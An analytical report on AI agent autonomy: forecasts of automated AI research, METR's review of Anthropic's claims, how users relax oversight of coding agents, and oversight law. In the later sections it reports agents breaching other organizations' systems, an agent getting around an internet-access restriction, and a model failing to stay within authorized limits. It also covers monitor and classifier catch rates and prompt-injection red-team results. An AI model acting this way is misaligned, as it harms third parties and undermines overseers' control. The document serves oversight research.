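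The trend in OpenAI's data offers a rough test of whether progress will be fast enough. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will grow from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to about 23 hours in March 2028. Agents would then complete, without help, about half of the tasks that take a person three working days, which would be impressive for an intern. To reach a 40-hour week by the same date, the horizon would have to double every 4.1 months, and to reach a working month of 167 hours, every 2.7 months.

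Progress might speed up if agents accelerate the research that produces better agents. Altman predicted in early December that AI progress would continue to accelerate through 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's data show only modest acceleration so far. Its progress since August 2025 was 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the research group Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 for the leading models since late 2024.

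Safety could also delay the automated researcher. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems, and says it will slow or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. Kahn reports that Pachocki, one of the two people who announced the 2028 date, expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

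Even if all four premises hold, they support only a forecast of an automated researcher that humans supervise. Showing that OpenAI could remove the supervisors would require further evidence about which mistakes the supervisors catch and how much harm those mistakes would do if nobody caught them.

### Results in 2027 that would count for or against the date

OpenAI could make the target checkable by publishing a definition in 2027 that lists the task types, sets a required success rate and describes what the supervisors will do. A definition published alongside the finished system would be much less useful.

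A new success chart would help in assessing the target if OpenAI kept the mix of tasks constant. If the trend since March continues, agents working alone should complete about 62% of tasks of four to eight hours by October 2027. A rate of 80%, along with frequent success on tasks of a week or more, would make March 2028 look realistic, while a rate still near 50% would make it look less likely. OpenAI should also report how often people intervene in multi-day tasks, since an average that covers only short tasks could hide that agents still depend on supervisors for longer ones.

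The best evidence would come from a larger version of the Kirgis study with newer models. If the original authors accepted 10 of 20 papers, the true acceptance rate would probably lie between 27% and 73%, which would be strong evidence that agents can do open-ended research. If they rejected all 20, the rate would be below about 14%, and an automated researcher by March 2028 would look unlikely.

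Another rise in agent-workdays or spending should barely change anyone's estimate of whether OpenAI will meet its March 2028 target. A long safety pause would make OpenAI less likely to meet the target, but it wouldn't show that the agents lack ability.

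## Anthropic's claims about automated research, and an outside review

OpenAI's target is March 2028. Anthropic has forecast earlier dates, one of which has already passed. Anthropic also makes rule-out claims, which state that a particular model can't yet do something, such as automate research. These claims matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets further requirements for models that have such abilities. A company has reasons to exaggerate its models' abilities in a forecast and to understate them in a rule-out claim, so both need checking.

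### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it after twelve. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quotes the forecast. Amodei added that programmers would still specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions, so he was not forecasting that AI would work without them.

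He didn't say whose code he meant, and the verdict depends on that.

| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Was it 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production code across the industry | Autumn 2025 | 20% to 25% | No |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Autumn 2025 | About 50% | No |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | Autumn 2025 | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Autumn 2025 | Nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly |
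| Code merged at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Close, but late |
| All Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments | Mid-2026 | 90% or more | Yes, but late |

The industry figure is weak evidence because The Information got it by asking Anthropic's chatbot, which cited various surveys and gave the forecast an F. Redwood's figures for Anthropic are estimates, based partly on private conversations with employees. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic, and the last one is an estimate by its leaders.

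About seven months after the forecast, Amodei said in an interview that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams". Most people would probably judge the forecast by merged code across the company, and by that measure he missed the date. Redwood expected this milestone to take 9 to 15 months instead of six, and the figure of over 80% came in month 14.

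Anthropic considers that figure conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines and that software wrote 8%, Claude would account for 89% of the lines that it or a person wrote. The share is probably much lower outside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 4.5% of public contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, though programmers there also use other AI tools.

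These percentages don't show that people can stop checking the code. As Claude wrote more of it, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful second check, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

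### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In the same month, Anthropic made a much larger forecast in its advice to the White House on AI policy, saying it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker does and to work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. He said its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

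Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares the confidence expressed in different versions of Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect", but the document it submitted said that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Amodei's original essay said they could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Redwood assumed a probability of about 50%.

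Redwood took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, the remote part of research at most companies in most scientific fields, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. It would consider the forecast wrong if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%.

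To avoid waiting until July 2027, Redwood also sketched a path by which powerful AI could arrive in March of that year.

| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | Work that AI completes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks of many months |
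| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. It based this on METR's time horizons, which would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026 if the trend at the time continued. It doubted that AI's help with research would accelerate this trend soon enough. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because computing power and research judgment would still limit the pace. Redwood had some sympathy for the reply that coding agents had barely worked 18 months earlier, so the trend's history was too short to trust much.

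METR recorded a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, so progress has been faster than Redwood expected. But it is still well short of the path to March 2027, on which AI would by September be completing most tasks that take many months. In October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Anthropic could be ahead of OpenAI, but it says Claude did no part of the company's research fully autonomously in August. The forecast isn't due yet, but fulfilling it would now take extraordinary progress in the remaining months.

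Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 date was still the company's view. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This forecast is easier to score because it includes probabilities, though neither date has passed. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If powerful AI can do all AI research by itself, someone who gives that a 30% chance by 2027 can hardly give powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027, unless he thinks companies will have such a system and not use it.

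### Ruling out an automated researcher with 16 answers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It claimed that the model couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers and so couldn't automate AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early proxy for other fields. The model had scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

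METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought it impossible would have given the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

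Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of these exchanges and saw no sign of strong pressure. However, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of worried employees but not raise it, because anyone who had misread the question in the other direction would have gone unnoticed.

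Even then, one of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. If Anthropic had kept the original answers, about 31% of participants would not have called replacement unlikely. With only 16 participants, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 11% to 59%.

Employees could also see what the survey was for. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening text described it as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this framing a minor issue, along with the small sample and the follow-up messages. It was more concerned about the answer scale and about relying on employees' impressions at all.

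METR also questioned the argument itself, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated but could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields.

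### Why METR agreed anyway, and on what terms

METR accepted that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the original report's evidence alone. It relied mostly on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after the model's release, so it supports the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. The review also didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had by the time METR published.

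METR's reviewers had more access than the public. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, results from its monitoring for faster progress, an internal review of the report and examples of the model's mistakes. They started their review on 6 March and sent Anthropic two versions of it on 27 April. METR (2026) also published the original version, which faulted Anthropic's presentation of the evidence. The updated version dropped that criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the 16 participants.

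Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but redacted nothing. It could also veto publication because the process was still a pilot. METR wants to limit future agreements to redactions. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if no review appeared. Still, a reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. Money is less of a concern, because METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

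### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR had a particular reason to distrust employees' impressions. In a 2025 trial, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Kwa (2026) recalls that the developers thought AI had reduced the time they took by about 20%, when it had increased it by about 20%.

Random assignment revealed this error. A developer who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, and so has to guess the difference. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

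The slowdown finding is out of date. In METR's later survey, engineers and researchers reported working about twice as fast with AI on average. METR couldn't run a new randomized trial to check, because developers were no longer willing to give up AI for half of their tasks. Their reluctance suggests the tools had become much more useful, but it also removed the best way to measure how much more useful. A trial limited to people who don't mind working without AI would leave out those who gain the most from it.

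In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was probably somewhat lower and cites METR's research as a reason.

The 2025 trial makes the survey of 16 employees slightly more credible. People in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and if Anthropic's staff did too, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more convincing. But judging your own speed is different from judging whether a model could replace a colleague once its tools improve, and few of the 16 could have had much experience of making that second judgment.

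### The R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, introduces the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index, an alternative to asking staff, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

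Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it does everything from spotting a problem to putting the solution into use, with no person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

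IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) compares the scale to the one for automated driving, but the level numbers don't match. A person still supervises AL4 work, so it is closer to Level 2 driving than to Level 4, and the 26% is a share of supervised work.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

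This covers far more work than a survey of 16 people and doesn't depend on how employees feel about their productivity. But one Claude model is not an independent check on another. It might read a confident message that a task is finished and miss the hour a person spent repairing the result. Outside experts could check for such errors by grading a random sample of tasks. With 300 tasks, they could estimate the share at AL4 to within about five percentage points.

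The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them into AL4.

Much of the real-time monitoring of these agents is automated. In August, about 30,000 of them were running at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but the index doesn't measure how closely.

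### Has research doubled its pace?

In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that reports a model's test results) said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. That seems hard to reconcile with engineers merging eight times as much code.

Kwa offers an explanation, which he presents as his own opinion and not METR's. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding. If their code output grows by a factor M and the rest of their work doesn't speed up, a standard economic model gives their total output as

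U = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, researchers produce about 2.8 times as much. That number hardly changes under different assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, but it does depend on the code being as valuable as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, researchers produce only about twice as much. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times as much.

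AI progress also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in which progress depends on labor raised to the power 0.55. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much, progress is then 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much.

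The index fits this account too. If Claude's 26% of the work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, they would finish 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Help with the other tasks would raise that figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it. The work that Claude leads could therefore have increased a lot without the pace doubling.

By November that had become much less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished data and interviews with researchers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in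 its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's central estimate doesn't quite contradict the April statement, even ignoring the six months between them. If the pace doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to a little over 1.5 times its earlier level. At the top of METR's interval, AI alone would have at least doubled the pace.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covers the company's August report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found a rule-out claim correct but poorly supported, whereas it now doubted that Anthropic could still rule out having reached its own threshold.

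Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though it allowed METR to disclose this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speedup could help other developers accelerate too, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is plausible, but it also means that the evidence needed to test Anthropic's rule-out claims will become harder to publish as its models get better at research.

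## How users of coding agents relax their oversight

Most of the evidence on how far Claude has automated Anthropic's own research is secret, but the company has published data on how much freedom its customers give the same models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from products that other companies build on Claude. The data suggest that people relax their oversight gradually, without waiting for any date a developer has announced.

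At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic timed each "turn", which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
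| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About the same |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, under 50 sessions of experience | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

The growth in long turns was measured at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, so it concerns a few ambitious uses. The experienced users are also unusual. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the results had probably stopped using the agent long before reaching that number.

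Experienced users interrupt Claude more often, even though they approve individual actions less often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the averages don't show that the people who turned off approvals are the ones who interrupt. Interrupting also doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

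Turning off approvals leaves other kinds of oversight in place. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched the agent as it worked and reviewed the result.

### Can models handle more than users allow?

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause and that users were learning to use abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December while people intervened less. Anthropic also mentions METR's nearly five-hour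 time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but accepts that it isn't directly comparable with turn length.

The smooth growth is good evidence that something besides new models contributed. It doesn't show that the extra freedom was safe, because that also depends on whether the less supervised work turned out about as well as the rest. The staff data give some support for this, although a Claude model judged whether the work succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers aren't typical users. The study didn't measure what happened to customers' work afterward.

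The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If so, changes in users and tasks could also have lengthened the longest turns in the autumn.

Several explanations could be true at once, and each predicts something different.

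| Why people watch less | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Models can handle more freedom | Unwatched work causes no more harm than watched work on similar tasks |
| Habit | The same users miss more planted errors as they gain experience, even on risky tasks |
| Fatigue | Users miss more errors late in a session and recover after a break |
| Easier tasks | The trend disappears among tasks of equal difficulty |
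| Changing user base | The trend disappears when researchers follow the same people |
| Unnoticed errors | Auditors find serious defects in work that users accepted |

The most useful study would have experts look for harm in a random sample of work that nobody reviewed, without telling them how closely the user had supervised the work. If they found no serious harm in 3,000 sessions, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Randomly assigning users to approval settings would also separate the effect of a setting from differences between the users who choose it.

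For now, easier tasks look like a weak explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that the work in an average session would have cost 27% more on a freelance marketplace at the end of that period than at the start. But a higher price doesn't necessarily mean the work is harder for Claude, and the mix of tasks changed a lot. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while running software, analyzing data and writing documents became more common.

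Users may also relax because a mistake would do them little harm. Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions in other companies' products as irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, found that people sensibly varied their oversight with risk, task complexity and trust. They also varied it with time pressure, which is not evidence of whether the agent is right.

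### People who check and still miss the error

The evidence for fatigue is more direct. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

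These testers may have cared less than developers with their own data at stake, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hasty to begin with. Even so, when refusals are this rare, an approval is weak evidence that somebody judged the action safe.

Users miss some errors for reasons other than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

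In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but the extra check was often rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't see what it meant. For instance, one program ignored refunds, so a useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero.

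Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This casts doubt on the hopeful reading of Anthropic's data, that experienced users give Claude more freedom because they have learned when to step in. However, the tasks were small and artificial, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.

Participants found half of the hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

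The effect may be worse over years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that relying on AI weakens the skills overseers need, and that developers make this worse by giving people too many approval requests and unreadable logs. Their paper reviews earlier research and has no new measurements of people using agents. Feedback may help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, although practice could explain part of the improvement.

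Better-timed oversight may help more than extra vigilance. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 people. When people supervised through a plan, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to correct the ones they saw did not improve as much.

### More code than people can review

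Even a careful reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

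The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

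The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at first, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none, a roughly ninefold increase. Reviewers approved many of the others without a comment, which they may do after a careful reading or a quick glance.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is the best evidence here for Anthropic's inference, because people reviewed less and no sudden drop in quality followed. But developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to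 maintain, so problems could still appear later.

Human review is a bottleneck at other companies too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want a human accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, forbids human code review in its instructions to agents.

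### Automatic checks in place of approvals

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to constant approvals (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)) and made it the default on most Claude Code plans in August. Before each action runs, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks it for signs of damage such as mass file deletion (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Nobody has to approve or watch the action, so the agent runs without human supervision if the user walks away.

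In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The share of errors caught, c in the formula p × (1 − c), was 0.89 for auto mode and 0.14 for people. Keeping human review as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%, because people refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If people's mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

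This strongly favors auto mode over routine approvals, but Anthropic was testing its own product on clearly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that used 128 ambiguous cases and found that auto mode missed 81%. A catch rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test cases, and the most important cases are those that resemble the dangerous actions agents attempt in real work.

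Developers also need to publish how often a check blocks harmless actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check stops 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it stops 89 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. If a person has to review every stopped action, more than nine in ten requests are false alarms, and approval fatigue returns. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system should limit how often it asks for approval, because too many requests can make it less safe.

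Attackers pose a different problem because they look for whatever a check misses. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, reports that a firm hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts in 72 scenarios against three models running auto mode, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate is below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or below about 4% if each scenario counts as one trial. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

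Harm in real use is the most important measure. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unintended harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is closer to the audit that would settle the argument, but users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. The sample also leaves out any harm in sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

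### Developers take some freedom back

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own agents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in July, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

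Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside security tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These incidents happened in the companies' own training and tests, so they don't show that ordinary users were wrong to turn off approvals. But a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that agents are safe. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, and an outsider judging its agents in June would not have known about any of them.

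The pauses also show that developers can take autonomy back after granting it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the restrictions only delayed its work. Taking autonomy back would be harder for a company that has stopped reviewing most of its code. It could halt its agents in a day, but it would still need people with the time and skill to check what the agents had already written.

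## Laws and outside checks on claims about AI agents

Developers and users have so far mostly decided for themselves how closely to watch AI agents, but a few laws, audits and voluntary schemes now limit or examine those decisions. These differ in who has to show what, to whom, and whether they have to show it before people stop watching an agent.

| Measure | Who has to show what | To whom | When |
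|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Sellers of high-risk systems: that people can oversee and stop them | Usually themselves, though authorities can check | Before sale, from December 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers: what the European Commission asks about a model | The Commission | On request, since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers: their practices | Auditors | Every year from 2028 |
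| Consumer-protection law | Any company: that its claims don't deceive | Regulators and courts | After the claim reaches the public |
| White House accord | Six companies: their internal controls | Outside auditors | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI: evidence on training and safeguards | Four research organizations | During training and internal use |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's staff: that a model can move to the next stage | OpenAI's own reviewers | Before each stage |
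| Singapore Consensus | Developers and users: that an agent is reliable | Nobody in particular | Before they relax approval |

Only the Singapore Consensus directly covers the decision to stop approving an agent's actions, and it isn't law. Unlike the IDx-DR trial for eye screening, none of these measures sets a maximum failure rate.

### Article 14 and chains of actions

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and notice when they are trusting it too readily. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) highlights the article's requirements that the overseer be able to override or reverse the output, and to interrupt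 the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider has to meet these requirements before it sells the system, but it assesses its own compliance for most of the uses on the Act's list. The customer must then assign oversight to competent people. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require constant monitoring, so people can dispute how much unsupervised operation it allows.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

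Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act doesn't define an agent, and the rules that apply to one depend on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies a recruitment agent as high-risk but lists mainly transparency and product-security rules for a coding agent. The law may therefore require less oversight of a coding agent that can delete a company's database than of a program that ranks CVs.

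Article 14 is easiest to apply when a system gives one answer that a person can accept or reject. A recruitment agent might read CVs, rank the applicants, book interviews and send rejections. If it takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Someone who sees only the final shortlist can't tell which step went wrong, and pressing a stop button won't recall rejection emails the agent has already sent.

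It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an agent, because one company may develop the model, another may build the agent, and a third may connect it to its own records. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may lead agents to evade oversight. They conclude that high-risk agents can't currently satisfy the EU AI Act if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

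The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply whether or not a use is high-risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from a developer, evaluate the model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

The incidents of 2026 that led to pauses happened during training, testing and internal use, so it matters how far such rules apply inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU rules and California's transparency law, covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

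### American audits, standards and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so states have acted first. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which addresses who does the audits but not what they must establish.

Annual audits are infrequent compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks later. At that pace, a developer would release four or five models between annual audits. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its procedures, but will often do so after customers have given the new agents access to their systems.

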